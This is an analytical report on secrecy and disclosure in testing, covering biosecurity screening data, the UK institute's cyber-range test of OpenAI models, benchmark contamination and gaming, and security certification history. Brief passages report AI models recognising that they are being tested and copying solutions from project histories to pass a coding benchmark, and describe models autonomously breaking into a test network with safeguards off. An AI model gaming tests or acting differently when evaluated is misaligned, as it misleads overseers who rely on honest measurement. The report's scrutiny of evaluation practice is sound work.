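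The existing tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences and missed thousands of them. After the researchers developed and deployed patches, the tools caught, on average, about 97 percent of the variants that seemed most likely to work like the original protein.

The 97 percent figure covers only the variants that a computer model judged most likely to work, and such predictions can be wrong in either direction. A patch also doesn't help when an order goes to a company that doesn't screen. One expert who commented for the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, raised a longer-term problem. Screening software looks for known proteins of concern, and it will be much harder to predict which newly invented proteins might be dangerous.

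### Tiered access through IBBIS

Wittmann and colleagues published the problem, the general method and the overall results, but withheld the redesigned sequences and some of the code. Scientists normally expect to see this material because they need it to repeat the analysis. The group therefore gave it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva that works on DNA screening, and let IBBIS decide who may have it.

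A researcher who wants the material has to tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Biosecurity experts review the request. IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by how much harm they could do, so a researcher who needs only the less hazardous files doesn't have to qualify for the rest. Successful applicants sign a use agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material that is no longer dangerous, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

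This is much more than Anthropic and the NNSA offered. A sceptical biologist with no connection to Microsoft can apply for the data, rerun the screening and check the 97 percent figure. No government clearance is necessary, so nationality need not be the barrier it usually is with classified information. Even readers who never apply benefit a little, because the researchers know that someone else may check their work.

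One weakness is that someone whom IBBIS has approved may find an error and be unable to show the public exactly where it is. Another is that several of Wittmann's co-authors worked for companies that make DNA or screening software, and Tessa Alexanian worked for IBBIS, which controls access to the data. The software would have been difficult to repair without its makers, who had good reason to want it repaired. But they also had reason to want the repair to look successful, and a critic might prefer to request the data from someone who had no part in the study.

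The delay seems easier to defend, because publishing in 2023 would have revealed the gap before anyone could close it. Security researchers usually handle software flaws the same way, telling the maker first and the public later. But for two years, anyone who had the same idea could have exploited the gap while most buyers and regulators didn't know about it.

### The UK institute's report on two OpenAI models

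On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest test network. CAISI's public reports on American and Chinese models had stopped nearly six months earlier. AISI released a short account for general readers, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

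Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with SpecterOps, an American security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak route planted for models to find.

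Each model started with a computer on the network and no login credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems without hints from AISI. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and a fault in AISI's equipment cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time.

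AISI also published times and costs. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Because AISI gave the number of runs, readers can judge how far chance might explain the result. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least about 74 percent on this network.

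The report is unusually frank about what made the test too easy. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't describe what an ordinary customer can do. The network had automated defences but no security team to notice an intruder. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' own protections because it worked badly in the simulation. The report also discloses a mistake by AISI that few people would otherwise have known about. An error in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into.

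Other limits may have lowered the results, which AISI treats as a minimum. The models had no internet access, and AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

It is less certain how much technical detail AISI left out on purpose. Zorz's account of the technical report describes the models' methods only in general terms: forming hypotheses, running experiments, building or repairing their own tools, and drawing on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. This detail is enough to support AISI's claim that the models did original research, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before, but it would not help anyone copy the attack.

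More realistic tests are more likely to produce results that should not be published. This gives the AI Security Institute (AISI) a good reason for restraint on Zero Energy that did not apply to its earlier tests. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier range, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. That range had 32 steps, so AISI could also report that the model completed 22 of them on average. AISI had chosen the weaknesses itself and knew beforehand what describing them would reveal. On Zero Energy, the models found their own way in, and some of their techniques may work against real companies.

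Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It said it was omitting technical details of flaws that might still be open to attack, so readers at least know what kind of detail is missing and why.

Outsiders cannot repeat the AISI test because they would need both Zero Energy and a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual safeguards. AISI has reason to guard Zero Energy because it plans to use it on other companies' models, and OpenAI offers a more permissive version of the model only to approved security users. Other tests can still provide some support for AISI's findings. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top category. The improvement is consistent with AISI's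 finding of a large jump between the two models, but the failures in the top category suggest that GPT-6 Astra's abilities still have limits.

OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its safety framework. OpenAI says a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the rating, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the results bear mainly on the second ability.

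The caveats published in AISI's report are very useful because they let readers argue that Zero Energy was not truly "hardened", given the router error and the missing security team. I think the rating is still justified, since the models had to invent ways through the remaining defences, but a reader can reasonably disagree. Outsiders cannot have a similar argument about the NNSA's findings on Claude.

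Details also help correct exaggeration. Some news coverage suggested that the model had done in five hours what took people five months. As Thesis9 points out, AISI spent those five months building the network, and nobody has published a comparison with human attackers on it.

AISI is a government body and does not depend on OpenAI for money, but it did depend on OpenAI for early access. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, a few days before the launch. Since AISI agreed with OpenAI's own rating, the episode does not show whether AISI would be as forthcoming about a result that OpenAI disputed.

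### The STREAM reporting standard

So far I have judged each publication on its own terms, so comparisons between them are rather loose. STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' standard for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, provides a common set of 28 criteria under six headings: the relevance of the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, the way evaluators drew out the model's abilities, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results.

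A reviewer gives each criterion one point if the report fully satisfies it, half a point if it partly does, and nothing otherwise. For example, a report gets half a point for including one test question with a sample answer, and the full point if it also states whether that question is typical of the test. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so all 28 do not usually apply to a single evaluation.

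The reviewer looks at only one document, so a company gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in somebody else's paper. This rule stops companies from scattering the evidence over several places and leaving readers to assemble it.

McCaslin and colleagues make two allowances for hazardous detail. A developer may black out much of a sample question, provided that the remaining text still shows how difficult the task is. Their invented example omits the pathogen, the genetic changes and hundreds of words of procedure, but a reader can still see that the question requires a detailed laboratory protocol. A developer also loses no marks for omitting other sensitive details if an independent party's statement covers the omission.

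The second allowance is sensible, but its value depends on what the third party says. Confirming that it has seen the test questions gives much less assurance than also confirming that they are hard enough to support the developer's conclusion. A developer may also prefer a third party that asks it few questions.

STREAM measures only how well a report describes an evaluation. A company could run a poor test and still score full marks by describing it perfectly. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. They designed the standard to measure reporting so that outsiders could see a test's flaws.

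### STREAM applied to the nuclear classifier

The Anthropic test is a hard case for STREAM because its subject is so secret. It is also a slightly unfair one, because STREAM is for reports on what a model can do, and Anthropic was announcing a safeguard in a blog post. The comparison below therefore adapts some criteria under the six headings.

| STREAM heading | Criteria | What Anthropic published | What it left out |
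|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | General concern about help with nuclear weapons | Type of attacker, pass mark, sample prompt |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | Synthetic prompts with harmful or benign labels; the NNSA's role in checking | Exact number of prompts; how many experts checked them |
| Drawing out abilities | 3 | Nothing specific to this test | Classifier version; whether prompts tried to evade it |
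| Performance | 3 | Detection rate, false alarms, accuracy, some experience from live use | Margin of error, number of runs |
| Baseline | 5 | Nothing | Comparison with human reviewers or a simpler filter |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusion that the classifier seems to strike the right balance | What result would have changed that conclusion; any disagreements |

Anthropic would score badly, but secrecy explains only a small part of the low score. The NNSA might well object to publishing a sample prompt or a precise description of the attacker. But a weapons designer would probably learn nothing useful from the number of prompts, the margin of error or the performance of a simple keyword filter on the same test. Anthropic could probably have added all three in a paragraph. AISI did much better on similar points when it named the exact models, gave the number of runs and said that the safeguards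 were off.

The NNSA's experts have the clearances and knowledge to vouch for the details that have to stay secret, and they have seen the results. However, Anthropic's announcement paraphrases the agency's judgement instead of printing a statement from it. The NNSA also helped build the classifier, so it would be vouching partly for its own work. A cleared scientist from outside the project could do the same job and would have less of a stake in the result.

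## Secret test questions and how AI developers game benchmarks

Evaluators often keep test questions secret even when the questions, such as those about bugs in web programs, wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. Secrecy helps prevent data contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data, and helps keep developers from tuning their models to the test. This is probably the strongest technical argument for secrecy, and it applies equally to harmless and dangerous subjects.

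### Contamination in a public programming test

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of AI programming for about a year and a half. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a set of 500 problems, each based on a real bug or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the old code, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. But the projects are public, so the original programmers' fixes are on the internet, where AI developers get much of their training data.

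In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company tested for contamination. For each problem, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the correct fix and the tests, then allowed it 15 turns to elicit what three other models had memorized. A separate AI judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to them. All three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification number.

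This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI also found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but didn't estimate by how many points. Even a small effect would have mattered, because the best score had risen by only six points in the previous six months.

The usual remedy is a held-out test set, made up of questions that the developer does not see. CAISI used some non-public benchmarks in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models released about two months earlier, but in CAISI's tests it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Contamination could explain the gap, but DeepSeek may also have reported the tests that suited its model best. CAISI also belongs to a government that would like Chinese models to be behind. Outsiders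 can't determine the cause of the gap without seeing the private questions.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

New questions give little protection if a developer can take a test many times and publish only its best result. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask any question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry statistical model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A model that scores 50 points higher than another should win about 57 percent of their contests.

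Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models under false names and could choose which one to make public. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

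Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the site was showing a Cohere model less often than rival models.

They also tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

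### How the best of several scores misleads

Suppose a developer tests N equally good versions of a model, and each score differs from the true value by a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ. Through luck alone, the best score will on average exceed the true value by σ multiplied by a number that depends only on N. Singh and colleagues' identical copies had 95 percent margins of error of about 21 points either way, so σ was about 11 points.

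| Versions tested | Expected gain in standard deviations | Expected gain in points if σ = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

A developer with 27 equally good versions would therefore publish a score about 22 points too high. In practice the versions differ, so the top scorer also tends to be a model that voters really prefer. If the true differences are as large as the random errors, the best of ten will score about 24 points above the average version, and half of that gain will be real.

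LMArena, which operates the Arena, argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that any gain from luck fades as new votes come in. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also correctly noted that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores could be ordinary noise. But a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

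LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. It objected to the claim that private testing could add 100 points, because the researchers chose the spread of scores in their simulation themselves. The main text of the paper by Singh and colleagues now gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, although a summary box still gives about 100 points from ten. Even a 50-point gain would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27, more than twice the noise in the researchers' own experiment.

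The two sides also disagree about favouritism. LMArena says that its policy, published in March 2024, lets any company test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues say only some providers seem to have known that they could test several versions at once. Both accounts could be true, since companies that did not know about the policy could not have used it.

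The researchers asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private versions each company can test at a time, for example to three. LMArena instead promised to say explicitly that companies may test several versions. It also promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

A developer may want a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities, so it would report its worst result rather than its best. In the invented power-network test described earlier, three successes in ten attempts put a model over the threshold. A model that truly succeeds 40 percent of the time has about a 17 percent chance of staying below the threshold in a single test. If its developer could run the test five times and report only the lowest score, that chance would rise to about 60 percent. Classifying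 the questions wouldn't prevent this. The evaluator has to decide beforehand which version counts and keep a record of every run.

### Questions that reach the developer during a test

A developer can also learn about a test when its model takes it. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, every question has to pass through them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 downloadable open-weight models received a combined 29.7 percent.

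To measure how much such data helps, the researchers trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain with human voters. The experiment suggests that a developer can tune a model to the kind of question on a test, even if the exact questions never come up again. It does not show that OpenAI or Google trained on the questions they received.

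### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, introduced the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. Its problems were new, very difficult and almost all unpublished. More than 60 mathematicians contributed under non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in popular online editors. Most people who followed the project seem to have assumed that no AI company could see the questions.

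On 20 December OpenAI announced a model called o3 and said it had solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath. Epoch revised its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support. Soon afterwards a post on the online forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the change and reported that many contributors had not known about the funding.

Epoch AI then gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement and did not get it until shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch could have told all the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but it told only some of them and did not name the company.

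Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu apologised in a reply to the LessWrong post and said OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the material. Besiroglu added that a held-out set allowed Epoch to check results independently. But Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that the institute was still developing that set and had not yet verified the 25 percent score, though the mathematician personally believed it was legitimate.

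A promise not to train on the questions would not have been enough. Several commenters on the post pointed out that OpenAI could run the benchmark on successive experimental models and keep the changes that raised the score. This would tune its models to the test without training on the questions, and its competitors could not do the same.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated, though the gap between its claimed score for o3 and an independent result looks suspicious. OpenAI claimed 25 percent, but Epoch tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10 percent, according to *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025). OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed, so the two scores may describe rather different systems.

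A later result is weak evidence against cheating. Epoch added Tier 4, a set of even harder problems, and withheld from OpenAI both the problems and the solutions for 20 of the 48 it used in tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once in two runs, five of them from the withheld set. The model therefore solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could not see and 11 percent of those it could. Cheating should have produced the opposite pattern, but the numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

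The change to Tier 4 was an improvement because a company that has only the problems can still pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It now states on its website that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

*AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for testing a system of AI agents on Tier 4. Epoch entered the problems itself and collected the answers, while the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems. The arrangement still required some trust in the developers, who presumably could have looked at their own system's records.

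FrontierMath suggests that keeping test questions secret does little to protect a test unless they are also kept from the company being tested. Epoch's rules kept the questions from the public and from OpenAI's competitors, but not from OpenAI, which had the strongest reason to misuse them. Even complete secrecy would not stop a model from recognising that it is taking a test, which models increasingly do.

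### NIST's evaluation platform

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that tests models on unreleased data in a closed computing environment and publishes the scores. Participation is voluntary. Organisations supply a suitable dataset and a task, and learn how well leading models perform on it. Developers supply models and learn how they compare with others.

AITE started with results from a single model on three tests, which cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. In its road map, NIST (2026) says it eventually wants hundreds of tests and enough security to handle controlled unclassified information from real operations. NIST's *FAQs* say that it already protects submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information. The public leaderboard is to list each model's name, task, score and margin of error.

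This is much more open than the classified cyber process, but NIST risks little by publishing the results because none of the three tests is obviously about a dangerous capability. NIST warns readers not to assume that a model will do equally well on new data, and says a result is not an endorsement.

NIST is a more neutral host than a company that sells models, but AITE could still have FrontierMath's problem. The road map doesn't forbid a company from supplying both a dataset and a model, so a company could know the questions its model will be tested on. It also doesn't limit how many versions a developer may submit. The separate participation agreement may cover both points, and NIST would be wise to publish those rules.

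### Errors in hidden questions

Secrecy also makes mistakes in a test harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The figure had risen by the time Epoch finished checking, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 percent of the original 350.

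Some of these errors had probably been there since the benchmark's launch 19 months earlier. Mathematicians would have been glad to point them out, but Epoch had published only a handful of the problems. Epoch deserves credit for finding the errors and announcing them prominently, since a less conscientious organisation could have corrected them quietly or never looked for them.

Outsiders can audit a test when its questions are public. After finding that SWE-bench Verified was contaminated, OpenAI recommended another programming test, Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited that test too, which it could do because Scale had published a large part of it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Publication also had a drawback. The Decoder reports that the testing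 firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how easily such faults escape notice. Three experts had independently reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release. OpenAI later had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved reliably, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In one problem, the tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Because the material is public, any programmer can check OpenAI's findings.

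Errors of this kind usually make models look less capable than they are. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that when Epoch corrected FrontierMath, scores rose across the board but the ranking of models stayed similar. The errors therefore mattered little to a reader who only wanted to know which model was best at mathematics. Errors could matter much more in a test with a fixed threshold, such as the American government's classified test of hacking ability. Faulty questions could leave a dangerous model below the threshold, and only people with a security clearance could find the mistake.

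## The Orange Book and the Common Criteria: who tests, who pays and how the rules are gamed

Governments were testing the security of commercial computers decades before anyone tested AI models, and they have organised the work in two ways. In the 1980s, a centre inside the NSA examined products itself, using criteria known as the Orange Book. Its successor, the Common Criteria, is an international standard under which the manufacturer chooses and pays a private laboratory to test the product, and a government body certifies the result. The NSA's centre was independent of manufacturers but very slow, whereas the private laboratories can handle many more products but depend on manufacturers for their income.

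### The Orange Book

In 1970 a US Defense Department task force under Willis Ware considered how to protect classified information on computers that many people shared. It recommended that the official responsible for each system have experts inspect and test it on their behalf. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, trace most of the banking industry's security standards to Ware's report.

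The Defense Department built on the report in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, nicknamed the Orange Book. The criteria sorted systems into classes from C1 up to A1, based on how carefully engineers had designed the mechanisms that kept classified information confidential. Manufacturers had a reason to apply for a certificate because a computer needed one if it held information at more than one level of secrecy, such as an inventory system with both Confidential and Secret records.

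Under the Orange Book, a manufacturer first had to find a government sponsor. Engineers at the National Computer Security Center, a division of the NSA, then examined the product closely, often for two to three years. Anderson and Fuloria write in *Certification and Evaluation* that certified products therefore always lagged well behind the rest of the market. But they also say that evaluations at the higher levels included rigorous penetration testing, which gave buyers reasonable assurance.

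The NSA had good reason to be strict because it was responsible for protecting the secrets these computers would hold. It also had little need to publish its findings, since secrecy does much less harm when the evaluator and the user have the same interests. Murdoch and colleagues note that Ware's report does not discuss publication, which they attribute to its assumption that a single agency would be responsible for the system.

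A similar delay would be much worse for AI, because developers would release several newer models before a two-year evaluation ended. The 30-day limit in the new American cyber process avoids this delay, but it gives testers about a thirtieth of the time that the Orange Book's engineers often took.

### How the Common Criteria work

European governments responded to the Orange Book with their own scheme. Government laboratories tested products only for the highest levels. Commercial laboratories, regulated by government and paid by the manufacturer, tested the rest. The Common Criteria adopted this model after the Cold War. Officials hoped to attract products from outside defence and bring down costs. Manufacturers have since used the standard for smart cards, firewalls and devices that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024)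 counted 5,394 Common Criteria certificates.

An evaluation covers a particular version of a product in particular configurations. The manufacturer describes these in a security target, which also lists the threats the product should withstand and the security functions the manufacturer claims it has. A protection profile is a template of requirements for a class of products, such as smart cards or databases. Buyers, manufacturers or industry groups can write one, and a manufacturer can base its security target on it.

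The assurance level, from 1 to 7, indicates how thoroughly the laboratory checks these claims, not how secure the product is. A level 6 certificate for a product that claims to withstand only a few threats may be less useful to a buyer than a level 3 certificate for one that claims to withstand many.

The Common Criteria are also an example of partial publication, as the main documents show.

| Document | Who writes it | What it contains | Public? |
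|---|---|---|---|
| Protection profile | Buyers, manufacturers or industry groups | Requirements for a class of products | Yes |
| Security target | Manufacturer | The product, the threats and the claims | Yes |
| Laboratory's detailed records | Laboratory | Steps, tools and full results | Usually not |
| Certification report | Government body | Summary of the results | Yes |
| Impact analysis report | Manufacturer | Effect of later changes or newly found flaws | No |

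A chip made by the German company Infineon shows how the process works. It is inside the YubiKey 5, a small device people plug into a computer to prove who they are when they log in. The chip stores secret keys and must protect them even if someone steals the device.

As the applicant, Infineon had to define the product, specify its security functions, choose an assurance level, settle the details of the evaluation with a certification body and prepare evidence (Matyas and Svenda, *sec-certs*, 2026). It chose level 6 with some extra requirements. A licensed laboratory then examined the chip and its software, including the source code, which outsiders do not see. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, issued the certificate. It issued five certificates for this model between 2014 and 2022, as Infineon submitted updated versions or sought re-evaluation.

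Other manufacturers can rely on such a certificate. Feitian put a closely related Infineon chip in a smart card, and Norway's certification body certified that card, or a very similar one, in 2018. If the laboratory that tested the chip missed a flaw, the card may well have it too.

The process costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and has not eliminated the Orange Book's delays. *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, by Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, puts the time for a level 4 certificate at one to two years, by which point the manufacturer has often released a new version.

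### The economics of vendor-paid laboratories

Anderson and Fuloria begin with the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 used cars for sale. Half are reliable and worth $2,000, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they might offer the average, $1,500. But owners of reliable cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality falls and the price drops towards $1,000. Security products have the same problem because buyers can't see their flaws.

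A certificate can solve this problem if it is easier to get for a good product than for a bad one. If a lenient laboratory will pass both for the same fee, buyers learn nothing from the certificate. It can even be a bad sign if dishonest operators find it cheaper to buy one than to behave well, as happened with the TRUSTe scheme's privacy seal. In 2006 the researcher Ben Edelman found that websites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be malicious as random websites.

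The buyer wants the laboratory to find flaws, but the manufacturer chooses the laboratory and wants a certificate quickly and cheaply. Competition between laboratories can therefore lower standards. The person harmed by a flaw may not be the buyer. For example, a shop buys a card terminal from a list approved by its bank, but a customer may lose money if the terminal leaks card details. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the losses from their mistakes.

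The US FIPS 140 standard for cryptographic equipment and software created the same conflict of interest by letting manufacturers choose and pay their laboratories. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites this conflict as one reason why NIST, which runs the scheme, began to move away from independent test laboratories.

Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons to replace a single government evaluator with a market. But they doubt that manufacturers should be free to choose both the laboratory and the level of testing when other people have to rely on the certificate.

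### Choosing a lenient laboratory

In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro said that manufacturers who did not get what they wanted from one evaluator were "walking down the street to a second evaluator". He insisted that this was not hypothetical, but the Route Fifty article that quoted him, *Under attack*, named no examples. Murdoch and colleagues also report that strict laboratories complained of losing business.

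Governments can revoke a laboratory's licence, but they have reasons not to. Anderson and Fuloria describe a dispute in the late 1990s over digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers drive. Britain and Germany objected that French proposals were insecure. The French responded by writing a protection profile that suited their industry and having an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government could then challenge the profile only by undermining confidence in its own licensed laboratories, so it let the French proposal through.

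As of 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. It is hard to believe that this was because the threat of losing it had kept standards high, given the clearly mistaken evaluations that the Cambridge researchers describe.

Secrecy makes leniency harder to detect, because outsiders can't repeat an evaluation without the laboratory's detailed records and, for much software, the source code. Shapiro wanted the whole trail of evidence to be public, but also pointed to a compromise in Microsoft's existing practice of showing its source code to selected researchers and universities. Tiered access of this kind would at least let someone the manufacturer does not pay check the laboratory's work.

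### Narrowing what the laboratory tests

A manufacturer can also get a strict laboratory to test the wrong thing. Microsoft obtained a certificate for Windows NT on computers without disks, which were of little use except as terminals for other machines. The certification report for a network camera assumed that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to its local network. Janovsky and colleagues infer that the laboratory probably did not test the camera's network connection, the part a buyer would most want tested.

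Protection profiles should prevent this by setting the same requirements for similar products. But manufacturers do not have to use them, and on average only 14 percent of the products in Kaluvuri and colleagues' data followed one. A profile can also be weak. In 1999 a group of manufacturers wrote one for cash machines and "elected not to include any security policy".

The IBM 4758, a device banks used to protect cryptographic keys, was the first product to reach level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140. Its hardware could detect drilling, X-rays and changes in temperature. But the evaluation did not cover the software that banks ran on it, and researchers at Cambridge found a way to extract the keys without touching the hardware.

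The device used triple-DES encryption, whose 112-bit keys consist of two 56-bit halves. Triple-DES encrypts with the left half, decrypts with the right and encrypts again with the left. If the halves are identical, the first two steps cancel out and leave ordinary DES, an older method with a 56-bit key that an attacker can find by trying every possibility. The software therefore blocked the export of a 112-bit key encrypted with a 56-bit one.

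However, the device did not check that the two halves of a key belonged together. An attacker could have it generate two 56-bit keys, find each by trial and error, and join them into a 112-bit key that the device accepted. This takes at most 2^57 trials instead of 2^112. The attacker could then export the bank's other keys encrypted under the known key and decrypt them. The search took two days in 2001. Most of IBM's customers had not realised that the certificate did not cover the whole system.

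An AI developer could narrow a test in much the same way by submitting a model without the tools that customers will connect to it.

### Card terminals that were "evaluated" but never certified

In 2008 *Thinking Inside the Box*, by Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, showed how to steal card details from two of the most widely used payment terminals in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. The researchers bought their terminals online for less than $20 each. Both models had passed Visa's security evaluation, which required a terminal to meet one of several requirements, for instance that defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000.

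The Ingenico terminal had a compartment in the back for optional extra cards. A bent paperclip, pushed through a hole in the compartment's wall, could touch the line that carried data between the customer's card and the terminal. The attack on the Dione terminal required a small drilled hole and a needle. The data line carried the customer's PIN unencrypted, along with enough information to copy the card's magnetic strip. A thief could use the copy and the PIN to withdraw cash. The researchers demonstrated the attack for the BBC on a terminal from a London shop, and the terminal's alarms did not go off.

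Both terminals protected the banks' own cryptographic keys fairly well. The banks could have encrypted the PIN too, but they chose cheaper cards that could not do this. That saved them perhaps $1 on each of about 70 million accounts. Customers then had to argue with their banks about withdrawals they had not made.

The Ingenico terminal had also passed what APACS, the British banks' trade association, called a "Common Criteria" evaluation. A licensed laboratory had tested it against a banking industry protection profile that required the terminal to resist devices that record PINs. But no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate. APACS itself had approved the terminal on the basis of a confidential report.

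The researchers asked for the report and the laboratory's name. APACS refused both and would not even say which country had licensed the laboratory. It said it knew of no credible evaluation process that made reports public. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that oversaw Common Criteria certification in Britain, told the researchers that every certified product must have a public report. It did not know of this terminal and did not object to the word "evaluated"; it would object only if a product were falsely called "certified".

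As a result, nobody could discipline the laboratory. GCHQ could not revoke a licence without knowing whose it was, or whether Britain had issued it. The secrecy also hurt customers in disputes with their banks. Murdoch and colleagues say that banks relied on certification as evidence in court but often withheld the reports, so customers could not ask an expert to look for gaps in the testing.

APACS replied that the attack was harder than the researchers had described, that criminals had simpler methods and that very few terminals had been compromised. The researchers knew of two cases in which prosecutors accused people of using altered terminals to steal eight-figure sums. If criminals already knew how to tamper with terminals, keeping the report confidential protected the laboratory and the banks more than it protected cardholders. The approval stayed in place, according to the researchers'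 question-and-answer page, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*.

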